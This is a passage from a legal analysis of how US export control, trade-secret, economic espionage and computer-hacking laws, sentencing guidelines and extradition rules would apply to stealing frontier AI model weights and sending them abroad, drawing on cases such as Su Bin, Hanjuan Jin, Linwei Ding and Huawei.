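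Few engineers at frontier developers are likely to be completely ignorant of export law, especially if they have had training on it or signed an acknowledgment. Such warnings helped convict Roth. Sotis's business partner told him that Commerce had ordered the company to hold the rebreathers until the department decided whether they needed a license. The rebreathers left the warehouse anyway, and Sotis told the exporter arranging the shipment that the Commerce agent had said nothing.

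Secrecy is weaker evidence of willfulness against a thief than against an ordinary exporter, because a thief has to hide the theft anyway. Marquette University Law School's *Seventh Circuit Criminal Case of the Week* (2009) observed that Pulungan's lies were easy to explain by his belief that he was violating a different law. Deception about export controls is more useful to a prosecutor. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an indictment over AI servers, which alleges that the defendants set up dummy servers to mislead inspectors. A message from the engineer asking Huawei to receive the weights through a front company "because of the sanctions" would be similarly useful.

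### Models whose training compute is secret

Pulungan also could not have looked up how the government classified his riflescopes. The published rule covered scopes "manufactured to military specifications". The State Department had told the manufacturer in 2003 that this model qualified but had not told the public. At trial, an official testified that it qualified but would not explain what the specifications were, and the judge told the jury to accept the official's conclusion.

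The Seventh Circuit compared this to "secret law". It held that the government had to prove that the scopes fit the published description, though some evidence might stay confidential. It also found that the unpublished decision made it hard to show that Pulungan, who was not an industry insider, knew the scopes needed a license.

A prosecution over a transfer made while 4E091 was in force would raise a similar problem. BIS had published the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but developers often keep the amount of computing they use secret, so a thief who read the rule might not be able to tell whether it covered the stolen weights. This is less troubling than an unpublished government decision, because the law was public and the developer could do the calculation. But prosecutors would still have to prove what the thief knew.

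Whether a defendant knew the number of operations used in training would depend on his role. An engineer who helped plan the training run might know it. A systems administrator with access to the finished file might know only that it was the company's best model, and an outside hacker might have only press estimates. Under *Bryan*, the administrator would not necessarily need to know the number. If he believed that it was illegal to send the company's best models to China without a license, and the training records showed that this model exceeded the threshold, a jury could find that he acted willfully. If he had never thought about export control, the records would prove that the model needed a license, but they would not prove anything about his state of mind.

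A prosecutor might accuse an administrator of willful blindness. The Supreme Court said in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011) that this requires a person to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. An administrator who suspected that the model was controlled and refused to open the compliance file might meet that test, but one who never considered the question would not.

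The Seventh Circuit suggested that the State Department could give people notice by naming the scopes it had already found to be covered, alongside the general description. A new list entry that named specific models would also give notice, because a thief could tell whether it covered the model he was taking without knowing how the developer had trained it.

### Civil penalties

A developer that makes an honest mistake about a recipient has not committed a crime, but it can face a civil penalty. ECRA allows a fine of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. According to University of Rochester guidance, the dollar figure rises with inflation each year. Commerce can also revoke licenses and prohibit future exports. The accused company gets a hearing within the agency instead of a jury trial.

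BIS can generally impose civil sanctions without proving intent. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), the D.C. Circuit held that an earlier export statute allowed such sanctions against a company that did not know it was violating the rules. According to BIS's penalty guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), many violations involve only simple negligence or carelessness, and BIS typically settles these for money or sends a warning. It is more likely to deny export privileges or seek a larger fine for gross negligence or a willful violation.

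Some civil cases, such as those about illegally exported items or military-intelligence users, still depend on what the defendant knew. Liability without intent matters most for the Entity List. If a developer sends weights to a foreign data center without noticing that the operator is a listed company, BIS can penalize the developer.

BIS could also fine the engineer who had never heard of export law. If Huawei paid him $5 million for the weights, the maximum fine would be at least $10 million. He might be unable to pay, especially after a court took the proceeds. An order denying export privileges could do more damage to a foreign company that bought the stolen copy. The order can keep the company from receiving anything subject to the EAR, and suppliers that ignore the order commit violations themselves.

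### Conduct abroad and extradition

A hacker in Shenzhen who takes weights from a server in Oregon cannot easily argue that his conduct was entirely foreign, because the export starts in the United States. The company in Dubai has a better argument, because American courts assume that a statute does not cover conduct abroad unless Congress has clearly indicated that it does.

In the Justice Department bulletin *Export Control Laws*, Fayhee, Dunlap and colleagues (2013) described the export statutes of the time as "not extraterritorial". They wrote that the statutes applied to goods and services exported from the United States and to the conduct of Americans and anyone else present in the country. Foreign middlemen usually fell under the statutes because they had contacted American suppliers, wired money to the United States or caused someone to file false shipping documents.

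ECRA directs the President to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under American jurisdiction, whether the person making the transfer is American or foreign. This is good evidence that Congress meant to cover a company in Dubai that sends American weights to Russia. Whether Congress also meant to punish a foreign company that buys the weights and runs them in its own country is less clear. The ban on buying or using illegally exported items applies to any "person", but the instruction to the President mentions foreign persons only in connection with transfers. A court would probably uphold a charge based on a reexport more readily than one based on use alone.

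Federal courts do not start a criminal trial without the defendant, so jurisdiction is of little use if he stays out of the country. The United States has no extradition treaty with China or Russia. In the AI server case, the Justice Department announced two arrests in March 2026, while the third defendant, a citizen of Taiwan, remained a fugitive. Prosecutors may have to wait until a defendant travels to a country that will hand him over.

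Extradition treaties usually require dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both countries. The two offenses can have different names and elements. Fayhee and colleagues reported successful extraditions from ten jurisdictions in export cases, including Canada, Germany, Singapore and Hong Kong, though the United States suspended its extradition agreement with Hong Kong in 2020.

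Unlisted weights are a difficult case for dual criminality. Many countries control exports of military and dual-use goods, but they may not have a rule like the Entity List that would forbid sending an unlisted file to Huawei. A foreign judge could conclude that the transfer would have been legal in the judge's own country. The treaty between the United States and the European Union makes extradition easier, because it allows extradition for offenses relating to the "import or export of commodities" even if the two sides control different goods. The defendant might argue that a file of weights is not a commodity, since American export rules distinguish commodities from software and technology, but a European court would not have to use the American definition.

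Fayhee and colleagues advised prosecutors to emphasize deception and to add charges such as fraud, smuggling or money laundering where the facts supported them. The case of Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, shows how a fraud charge can help with extradition. Canada arrested her in 2018 at the request of the United States, and her lawyers argued that the case was really about American sanctions on Iran that had no equivalent in Canada. In 2020 a Canadian judge ruled that the alleged conduct, misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran, could amount to fraud in Canada. The extradition case continued until 2021, when Meng reached an agreement with American prosecutors and returned to China.

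For stolen weights, the natural equivalents are theft of trade secrets and computer hacking, which many countries also punish. The fraud charges that prosecutors use against smugglers may not fit, because a hacker who took the file probably would not have lied to a shipping company or customs office. Under the rule of specialty, the United States can generally try an extradited person only for the offenses that the other country approved. If a foreign court approved extradition for hacking and theft but rejected the export charge, prosecutors could not try that charge unless the other country later agreed.

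## What trade-secret, economic espionage and hacking law already punish

American prosecutors would normally start with theft and hacking charges, which do not depend on whether the transfer needed an export license.

### The two theft offenses

Section 1832 of title 18, part of the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, covers ordinary theft of trade secrets. To convict the engineer, prosecutors must prove that the weights were a trade secret and that he knowingly took, copied or sent them without authorization. They must also prove that he intended to benefit someone other than the developer economically, and that he intended or knew that the theft would injure the developer. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014).

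Injury is usually not hard to prove. Hanjuan Jin, a software engineer at Motorola, took documents about iDEN, a mobile phone system. She argued that she could not have harmed Motorola because newer systems were replacing iDEN. The Seventh Circuit answered in *United States v. Jin* (2013) that iDEN still had about 20 million customers, whom rivals could have won over by copying it cheaply. Motorola would also have had to warn those customers that outsiders might be able to listen in. By the same reasoning, an engineer who stole last year's model could not defend himself by arguing that the developer had since released a better one.

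The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. Under an earlier version of this requirement, the Second Circuit in 2012 reversed the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a Goldman Sachs programmer who had taken the code for the bank's private trading system, because Goldman never meant to sell the system. Congress broadened the statute later that year, and it now plainly covers a model that customers use through an API. Whether it covers a model built only for the developer's own researchers is less certain, although prosecutors could argue that the model relates to the products those researchers make.

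Economic espionage under section 1831 carries up to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that the offense would benefit a foreign government, a foreign agent or a foreign "instrumentality", which includes a company that a foreign government substantially owns or controls. They do not have to prove injury to the developer, an economic benefit or a connection to commerce. A private startup in Shenzhen is not an instrumentality merely because China's government encourages companies to work on AI.

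Both sections also punish attempts and conspiracies as severely as completed thefts. In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), the Third Circuit held that prosecutors charging an attempt or conspiracy need not prove that the information was a trade secret. An engineer who sells an undercover agent a worthless file, believing that it contains the weights, can therefore be guilty. The developer also does not have to show the real file to the defense in such a case.

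### The hacking offense

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds their authorized access, and obtains information from it. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the information was a trade secret or that the developer guarded it well. The maximum sentence for a first offense is five years if the information is worth more than $5,000 or the hacker acted for financial gain. An intruder who deliberately damages the developer's systems, for example with destructive malware, faces up to ten years.

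The engineer in the hypothetical probably did not commit this offense. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a police sergeant who had searched a license-plate database for money. The Court held that a person exceeds authorized access only by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to him, and the sergeant had been entitled to use the database. The engineer was likewise entitled to open the file, though not to take it. He would be liable if he had used a colleague's password to reach a server closed to him.

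### Whom these laws reach

Section 1837 applies both theft offenses to conduct abroad if the offender is a U.S. citizen, permanent resident or organization, or if "an act in furtherance of the offense" took place in the United States. The engineer meets the second condition because he copied the file in California.

The hacker in Shenzhen never entered the United States, but his commands ran on a server in Oregon. In a similar case, *United States v. Ivanov* (2001), a federal court in Connecticut held that a hacker in Russia had committed his offenses partly in the United States because he had taken control of a company's computers there. The hacking statute also covers computers abroad if their use affects American commerce, so it would apply if the Shenzhen hacker stole weights from the developer's data center in Ireland. Prosecutors can therefore charge him with both hacking and trade-secret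 theft.

A foreign buyer is harder to prosecute, even though both theft offenses cover anyone who buys or possesses a trade secret knowing it was stolen. If a company in Dubai agreed to the deal before the engineer copied the file, his copying was an act in furtherance of their conspiracy. But if the company bought the file months later from a broker in Vietnam, it could argue that nothing in furtherance of its own offense happened in the United States.

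The Seventh Circuit read the phrase broadly in *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024), a civil case about stolen radio technology. The court found it sufficient that Hytera, a Chinese company, had promoted the resulting radios at American trade shows. A buyer that sold access to a stolen model to American customers would be in a similar position, but a buyer that used the model only in its own country might escape liability. Export law can cover the second buyer if it knew that an earlier transfer had violated the EAR.

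None of these statutes covers a transfer the developer genuinely consents to. Section 1831, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Economic espionage*, covers anyone who obtains a secret "by fraud, artifice, or deception", so a foreign company that lied to get the weights could still be guilty. An executive who secretly sold them for personal profit would also be stealing from the company. But if the board knowingly approves a sale to Huawei, only export law makes the transfer a crime.

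| Offense | What prosecutors must prove | Whom it reaches | Maximum prison term per count | Does it cover a transfer the owner consents to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | A trade secret related to commerce; knowing theft, or knowing receipt of stolen secrets; intent to benefit someone else economically; intent or knowledge that the owner will be injured | The engineer; the hacker; a buyer who knows of the theft, if there is a sufficient American connection | 10 years | No |
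| Economic espionage (section 1831) | A trade secret; knowing theft or receipt; intent or knowledge that the offense will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent | The same people, if they have that intent or knowledge | 15 years | No |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intentional access without authorization or beyond authorization; obtaining information | The hacker; an insider who enters a system closed to him | Usually 5 years for stealing valuable information | No |
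| Unlicensed export (ECRA) | An item subject to the EAR; a license requirement; a transfer without the license; willfulness | The engineer, the hacker, the developer, and a buyer who sends the weights on or knows of an earlier violation | 20 years | Yes, if the transfer needed a license |

### Proving that the weights were a trade secret

Information is a trade secret only if it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Unpublished weights should meet this test easily, since even distillation does not reveal the original numbers. The defense would have a stronger argument if another thief had already posted the weights, or if the developer had been about to publish them.

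The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, so the defense can challenge the developer's security. The trial court's findings in Counsel Stack's *United States v. Hanjuan Jin* show that a company can meet this requirement despite several faults. Motorola had guards, cameras, access cards, passwords, firewalls and yearly training on confidential documents. But the guards did not search every bag, and staff could plug in USB drives. The system that held the documents had no alarm for mass downloads, because it would have gone off falsely too often.

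Jin kept her access while she was on medical leave and sometimes logged in from a computer at Lemko, another telecommunications company. Shortly before she tried to leave for China, a security camera recorded her carrying two bags out of a Motorola building. She went back in and came out with her arms full of papers and binders while a security officer held the door for her. The judge still convicted her of stealing trade secrets, and the Seventh Circuit described Motorola's precautions as elaborate.

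A frontier developer would probably pass the same test, but the trial might be uncomfortable for the company. Several developers have published commitments on how they will protect their weights. A defense lawyer could compare those commitments with what the company did, and ask why no one stopped the engineer from copying two terabytes. A judge can order the secrets themselves kept confidential, but the developer's security staff would still have to testify. Prosecutors can avoid the question of reasonable measures by bringing an export charge.

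### Proving intent to benefit a foreign government

The evidence connecting Jin to the Chinese state was unusually strong. Customs officers stopped her at a Chicago airport in February 2007 with a one-way ticket to China, $31,000 in cash and more than a thousand Motorola documents. She planned to work for Sun Kaisens, a company that develops telecommunications technology for the Chinese military. She also had Chinese military documents, many marked secret, and the trial judge found that she had already worked on military projects for Sun Kaisens.

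The judge still acquitted her of economic espionage. Willamette Law Online's *United States v. Jin* (2012) reports that prosecutors had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that she intended to supply the secrets to the country that would benefit. The military documents helped her because they described systems that needed capabilities iDEN lacked, such as much faster data transmission and resistance to jamming. She said she had taken the Motorola documents to refresh her knowledge. According to the Seventh Circuit, the judge believed she was guilty but did not think the government had proved it.

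A thief who took frontier weights could not easily argue that China's military had no use for them, because an intelligence service could use a general-purpose model for translation, analysis or hacking. But that would not prove the thief meant to help the Chinese government, since he might only want to get rich at a startup. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported that in August 2026 a judge overturned the espionage convictions of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for lack of evidence of such intent, but left his trade-secret convictions in place.

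Direct contact with foreign officials makes economic espionage much easier to prove. Walter Liew's company was convicted of conspiring to commit economic espionage over a process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. The Justice Department said the evidence showed that Liew had met with the Chinese government in the 1990s and learned that it considered the technology a priority. An engineer who discussed model weights with an official, or applied for state money by promising to deliver them, would leave similar evidence.

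Even then, a jury may convict on only some of the charges. Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at General Electric, sent turbine designs to a business partner in China. The jury convicted him of conspiring to commit economic espionage, acquitted him of two counts of economic espionage and two of trade-secret theft, and could not agree on seven other counts, according to UPI's *Ex-GE employee sentenced for stealing trade secrets for China* (2023).

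An export charge does not require intent to benefit a foreign government, so prosecutors could fall back on it if their evidence of that intent is weak. It would probably not help against an engineer who sent the weights to an ordinary unlisted startup, because that transfer needed no license.

### The theft guideline

Federal judges begin with the sentencing guidelines, which assign each offense a level and each level a range of months. They may sentence outside the range but not above the statutory maximum. The figures here apply if the engineer has no criminal record, and exclude adjustments such as a reduction for pleading guilty.

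Section 2B1.1 of the sentencing guidelines covers trade-secret theft, economic espionage and most hacking. For the two theft offenses, the offense level starts at 6 and rises with the victim's loss. Until November 1, 2026, a loss of more than $550 million added 30 levels. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) adjusted the loss table for inflation and raised that threshold to $750 million.

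If the loss is that large and the engineer knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government, four more levels apply:

6 + 30 + 4 = level 40, or 292 to 365 months.

That is roughly 24 to 30 years. For a loss of $600 million, the old table also gave level 40, but the new one gives level 38, or 235 to 293 months. A court normally uses the manual in force on the day of sentencing, unless that would unconstitutionally increase the punishment, in which case it uses the manual from the day of the crime. An engineer who stole the weights in 2025 would therefore benefit from the change.

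Even when no foreign government is involved, the theft guideline adds two levels if the thief knew or intended that the secret would leave the United States. This increase applies whether or not the transfer needed a license. With a loss above $750 million, an engineer who sent the weights to a private startup in Shenzhen would be at level 38.

The size of the loss is arguable because the developer still has a copy of the weights. The guidelines let a judge estimate the loss from what the secret cost to develop or from how much value it lost. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the hypothetical model's training run of 116 days on 30,000 chips cost about $167 million, which adds only 24 levels. The engineer would then be at level 34 (151 to 188 months) if a foreign government was to benefit and level 32 (121 to 151 months) if not. Including research staff, data and failed experiments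 could raise the figure above $750 million. The defense would respond that a copy on one foreign server had destroyed only a small part of that value.

An acquittal for economic espionage now matters more at sentencing than it did for Jin. Her judge acquitted her of that offense but still added two levels, the increase then in force, for benefit to a foreign government. This brought her to offense level 28, with a guideline range of 78 to 97 months. Under the current manual, a judge generally cannot count conduct for which the defendant was acquitted in federal court. The two-level increase for taking the secret abroad would still apply to a defendant like her, because it does not depend on who benefits.

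### The export guideline

Section 2M5.1 of the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines covers export violations. It sets a base offense level of 26 (63 to 78 months) if the offender evaded "national security controls" or controls on the spread of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or if the offense involved a financial transaction with a country that supports international terrorism. Other violations are at level 14 (15 to 21 months).

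The sentencing guidelines do not define "national security controls", but the Ninth Circuit considered the phrase in 2024 in *United States v. Shih*. Yi-Chi Shih, an engineering professor in Los Angeles, had arranged for an American factory to make microwave chips for a Chinese weapons developer. He argued that the controls on the chips served foreign policy rather than national security, because the United States had adopted them under an international arrangement. The court approved offense level 26 because BIS gave national security as one of its reasons in the chips' control-list entries. The judge had originally sentenced Shih to 63 months using level 14, then to 85 months using level 26.

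This is a problem for ECCN 4E091, because its license requirement was in section 742.6, on regional stability. The eCFR's *Regional stability* (2026) states that these controls "are maintained in support of U.S. foreign policy". The opinion in Shih's case also lists regional stability and national security as separate reasons for control. If a court follows the same method, a violation of a control based only on regional stability would be at level 14.

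Prosecutors could reply that the distinction is artificial. The Department of Commerce's *Regional Stability* (2005) described these controls as a way to stop exports from building up a country's military and upsetting the regional balance of power. BIS justified the 2025 control on weights mainly by military, cyber and weapons risks. In *United States v. McKeeve* (1997), a case about computer equipment for Libya, the First Circuit refused to second-guess the executive branch's view of which exports threaten national security. The Ninth Circuit has cited that case.

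Offense level 14 is still the better reading for a control that rests on regional stability alone. Deferring to the executive branch means accepting the reasons it chose, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can cite national security when it wants to. BIS notes that many items are controlled for both reasons. If it lists model weights again, it could avoid the dispute by giving national security as a reason in the entry.

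Unlisted weights have no control-list entry to consult. A transfer that breaks the rule on chemical or biological weapons fits the text of level 26. Knowingly sending weights to Chinese military intelligence probably does too, since it is hard to see what that rule protects other than national security. Entity List violations are less clear, because a judge would have to look at why BIS listed the particular company.

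The choice between levels 26 and 14 matters most when the owner consents to the transfer, because no theft guideline applies. If a developer's chief executive knowingly sent the company's weights to Huawei without a license, a judge who followed the range would sentence him to more than five years in prison at level 26 and less than two years at level 14.

### What an export count changes

Adding an export count usually would not change a thief's sentencing guideline range. Under the rules that took effect in November 2026, the court calculates the theft and export levels separately and uses the higher one, so a theft at level 40 and an export at level 26 would produce a range based on level 40. For someone who sent stolen weights to a private company abroad, the export count would raise the range only if it carried level 26 and the loss was $5 million or less.

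An export count raises the statutory cap. One count of economic espionage allows at most 180 months, but the level 40 range begins at 292. If a defendant is convicted on several counts, the judge should, under the guidelines, impose consecutive sentences as far as necessary to reach the range. Adding a trade-secret count brings the cap to 300 months. An export count adds another 240, so the judge could impose any sentence in the range.

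The difference is larger if prosecutors can't prove benefit to a foreign government. With one trade-secret count, the engineer at level 38 can be sentenced to at most 120 months, about half the bottom of his range. An export conviction would raise the cap to 360 months and allow a sentence anywhere in the range. But if the judge accepted the $167 million loss estimate, the range would be 121 to 151 months, and the export count would allow at most 31 more months within that range.

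Prosecutors can sometimes raise the maximum sentence in other ways. They may be able to charge several thefts if the engineer took several secrets. Wire fraud carries up to 20 years, the same as an export violation, and could apply if he deceived the developer to get the file.

Judges have often stayed far below the cap for trade-secret theft. Jin received 48 months, partly because of her poor health, and Zheng received 24. Chenguang Gong took files on missile-detection sensors, including some that his employer had marked "EXPORT CONTROLLED". Prosecutors valued the secrets at hundreds of millions of dollars, but he pleaded guilty to one trade-secret count and received 46 months, according to CBS News' *California man sentenced to federal prison for stealing missile tracking secrets*. A higher cap would not have changed any of these sentences, but it is more likely to matter for someone like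 Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who was extradited to the United States and convicted of economic espionage. UPI reported that he received 20 years, which is more than a single espionage count allows.

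## How export charges have been used in technology theft and AI chip cases

American prosecutors have charged data theft as an illegal export, but the closest precedent involved military files that required an export license. When insiders at Google and a defense contractor stole files, prosecutors used theft and espionage law. Their recent AI export cases involve chips and servers, which are on the control list.

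### Hacking charged as an illegal export

Su Bin, a Chinese citizen who ran an aviation business, helped Chinese military officers steal data about American aircraft between 2008 and 2014. One partner broke into company networks and emailed Su lists of the files he could reach. According to the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin*, Su sent back a list with the useful files highlighted and later translated some of the stolen material into Chinese. The targets included Boeing servers in California that held detailed files for making parts of the C-17 military transport plane.

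Canadian authorities arrested Su in July 2014 on an American warrant. He eventually waived extradition, and in March 2016 he pleaded guilty to a single count of conspiring both to hack and to export military data without a license. The count carried a maximum of five years in prison. A judge sentenced him to 46 months, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced*. The plea agreement refers to his two partners only as unindicted co-conspirators.

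The agreement treats hacking into an American server and sending its files to China as an export. For that part of the conspiracy, it lists four elements: someone in the group sent information out of the United States "by any means", the information fell under the State Department's Munitions List, nobody had a license, and Su knew that exporting the data without one was illegal. Su admitted knowing this. The group also noted in some of its reports that the data was export-controlled, which would have been strong evidence of willfulness at trial.

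Prosecutors could cite this case against a hacker in Shenzhen who downloads weights from a server in Oregon, but it would have little legal authority. Because Su pleaded guilty, no court had to decide whether a hacker abroad is an exporter. The license requirement was also much simpler in Su's case. Su admitted knowing that it was illegal to send the military files to any country without authorization, whereas unlisted weights need a license only for certain destinations, recipients and uses.

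Su's customers might have met one of those conditions. His group addressed its reports to the Second Department of the Chinese military's General Staff, which handled military intelligence. After a reorganization in 2016, that work passed to the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department, which BIS names in section 744.22. If a similar group stole unlisted weights today and knew they were going to that bureau, it would need a license to export them.

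The export charge also seems to have affected Su's sentence. Both sides accepted offense level 26 for the export. For the hacking, they agreed only on level 8 and disputed up to 16 more levels for financial loss and up to 4 more because the theft benefited a foreign government. The hacking would have reached level 28 with all the disputed increases, but without any of them, Su's range for hacking alone would have been zero to six months.

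The court had to use the higher level, so the export charge put Su at level 26 or above before any reductions. Subtracting three levels for his guilty plea gives level 23, where the range starts at 46 months, the sentence he received. The judge could have reached 46 months another way, but the match suggests that the export level was decisive.

Prosecutors also promised not to argue that the loss exceeded $2 million, although developing and producing the C-17 had cost billions. An export charge is useful when copied data is hard to price. Such a charge might be less useful for weights, because Su's offense level came from a separate guideline for arms exports.

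### Why Linwei Ding faced no export charge

Linwei Ding worked on software for Google's AI data centers. Starting in spring 2022, he copied internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. By the government's count, he had moved 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, by spring 2023 (Courthouse News Service, *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*). In December 2023, he downloaded the files to his personal laptop.

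The documents covered Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. They would have helped a rival build a system for training models, but they were not the weights of a finished model. During the same period, a Chinese startup offered Ding a job as chief technology officer, and he later founded his own company in China. In one document, his company proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

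Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. They later expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each for every category of secrets. A jury convicted him of all 14 counts in January 2026, according to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

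Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions in August, largely because of timing. The uploads had ended by April 2023, but the evidence that Ding planned to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September and October. Prosecutors replied that he had intended to work with them from the start, and that the download in December was part of the same crime. At a hearing, Chhabria told prosecutors they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

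On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding on the remaining counts to 12 months minus one day in prison, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). He ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. The defense had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing for a guideline range of zero to six months because Google had suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Chhabria thought the offense was too serious for a sentence without prison and cited the need to deter others.

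An export charge, unlike the espionage counts, does not require intent to help a foreign government, but prosecutors would have needed to prove an export. Copying the secrets to a personal account was not enough, and The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded them to anybody.

Google did not make a deemed export by giving Ding access, either. He was a Chinese citizen, but Mint noted that he had been a permanent resident of the United States since 2021.

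Prosecutors might have had a better case for an attempted export. The Cipher Brief reported that Ding booked a one-way ticket to Beijing before resigning from Google. If he had boarded the plane with the files on his laptop, he would have exported them. The download and the ticket might count as a substantial step toward export, but prosecutors would have had to prove that he meant to take the files with him.

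Prosecutors would also have had to prove that at least some of the files needed a license for China and that Ding knew he could not lawfully take them there. They may have been able to prove the license requirement, since BIS has restricted technology for developing certain advanced AI chips since October 2022. Proving his knowledge would have been harder, because the theft alone could explain his secrecy.

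Prosecutors do not appear to have explained the choice publicly, but the most likely reason is the lack of evidence of a transfer. They are unlikely to have overlooked export law, because the Justice Department credited the case to its Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint effort with Commerce that often brings export cases.

### Export-controlled files that stayed in the country

Chenguang Gong's case shows even more clearly that taking export-controlled files is different from exporting them. In an FBI affidavit supporting Gong's arrest, *United States of America v. Chenguang Gong*, Neyman (2024) described how Gong copied more than 3,600 files from his work laptop to three personal drives on 16 days in March and April 2023. His employer, a research company in Malibu, was developing sensors to detect missile launches. Many of the files were marked "EXPORT CONTROLLED".

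Gong copied more than 1,800 of the files after accepting a job at a direct competitor. The company searched his office on April 26, found one of the drives and fired him. The FBI searched his home in May and found some of the company's files on other devices, but it did not find the two remaining drives.

Between 2014 and 2022, Gong also applied repeatedly to Chinese government programs that recruit foreign-based experts. In a 2019 email quoted in the US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*, he said that he "took a risk" by traveling to China for the programs because he worked for an American military contractor. In his applications, he proposed projects similar to his work for several of his employers and promoted the projects' military uses.

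The complaint nevertheless charged only trade-secret theft, and Gong later pleaded guilty to one count. He received 46 months in prison, the same as Su, and a $100,000 fine. His applications to the Chinese programs supported the prosecution's argument for a heavier sentence. They also showed a possible motive for sending the Malibu company's files to China, but all of them dated from before he joined the company.

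The affidavit's summary does not describe any transfer of the Malibu company's files abroad. Gong was an American citizen as well as a Chinese one, so his access to the files was not an export to China. An export charge would have depended on what happened to the missing drives. A warning on a file helps prove that a defendant knew about export controls, but prosecutors still have to show that he sent the file abroad or tried to.

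The engineer in the hypothetical leaves stronger evidence of an export than Ding or Gong did because he uploads the weights directly to Shenzhen. If he first copied them to a personal drive and the developer caught him the next day, his case would look much like theirs.

### Huawei's sanctions and theft charges

On November 24, 2026, a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Huawei of sanctions violations and conspiring to steal trade secrets. Prosecutors based the sanctions and trade-secret charges on different conduct, rather than charging the same technology transfers under both theft and trade law.

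The sanctions charges were about Huawei's business in Iran. JURIST's *US federal judge rejects bid to dismiss criminal charges against Huawei* (2025) reported allegations that the company used Skycom, a Hong Kong-based shell company, to mislead banks about that business. Sanctions law restricts both American goods and American financial services for Iran, so moving dollars through American banks can violate it even if no technology leaves the United States.

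The trade-secret charge covered alleged thefts from American companies over two decades. Prosecutors tried to prove that Huawei had copied Cisco source code for its own routers and stolen antenna technology from Quintel, according to Cybernews' *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business*. Jurors also watched a video that prosecutors said showed a Huawei employee slipping part of a T-Mobile testing robot into his backpack.

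The original 2018 indictment concerned the banks and Iran. In 2020, prosecutors added charges of conspiracy to steal trade secrets and racketeering conspiracy, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese Telecommunications Conglomerate Huawei and Subsidiaries Charged in Racketeering Conspiracy*. Racketeering law lets prosecutors combine separate crimes into one case if those crimes form a pattern in how an organization is run.

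The jury acquitted Huawei of the racketeering charge and of conspiring to obstruct justice, but convicted it on the other ten counts. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026) reported that the jury also found three subsidiaries guilty. The judge plans to sentence Huawei in September 2027, and the company intends to appeal.

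Huawei's lawyer argued that much of the supposedly stolen material was already public, saying "You can't steal a secret that isn't a secret" (The Korea Times, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*, 2026). An export charge might not avoid this defense, because the EAR generally does not cover published technology either.

The verdict is still a notable success for theft law, because American prosecutors have had trouble convicting Chinese companies. A judge cleared the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua of economic espionage and other charges over data from its American rival Micron, as the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges* reported. In the Pangang case, the first economic espionage prosecution of a company owned by the Chinese government, the Justice Department dropped the charges during the trial and, according to Sidley's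 *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, gave up the right to bring them again.

### AI chips and servers

Prosecutors have used export law much more against people who smuggle AI hardware. The smugglers generally buy the chips, so there may be no theft to charge. The control list defines the chips by their technical features, and exporting them to China requires a license even if the buyer is a company with no military connections.

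Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The Cipher Brief reported that they used falsified shipping records to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China financed the operation. Hsu remained free on bond while awaiting sentencing, according to the US Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

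That announcement also covered charges against two other men, Yuan and Gong (not Chenguang Gong). Prosecutors accused Yuan of conspiring to violate ECRA. They accused Gong of conspiring to smuggle goods out of the country, which carries up to 10 years in prison. The smuggling statute makes it a crime to send any "merchandise, article, or object" abroad contrary to law. A crate of chips clearly fits that description, but a defendant could argue that a file of weights does not.

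The Super Micro case involves larger sums. The Justice Department alleges that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker, and two other men conspired to sell billions of dollars' worth of servers to buyers in China, used a pass-through company to conceal the real customers, and deceived inspectors with dummy servers.

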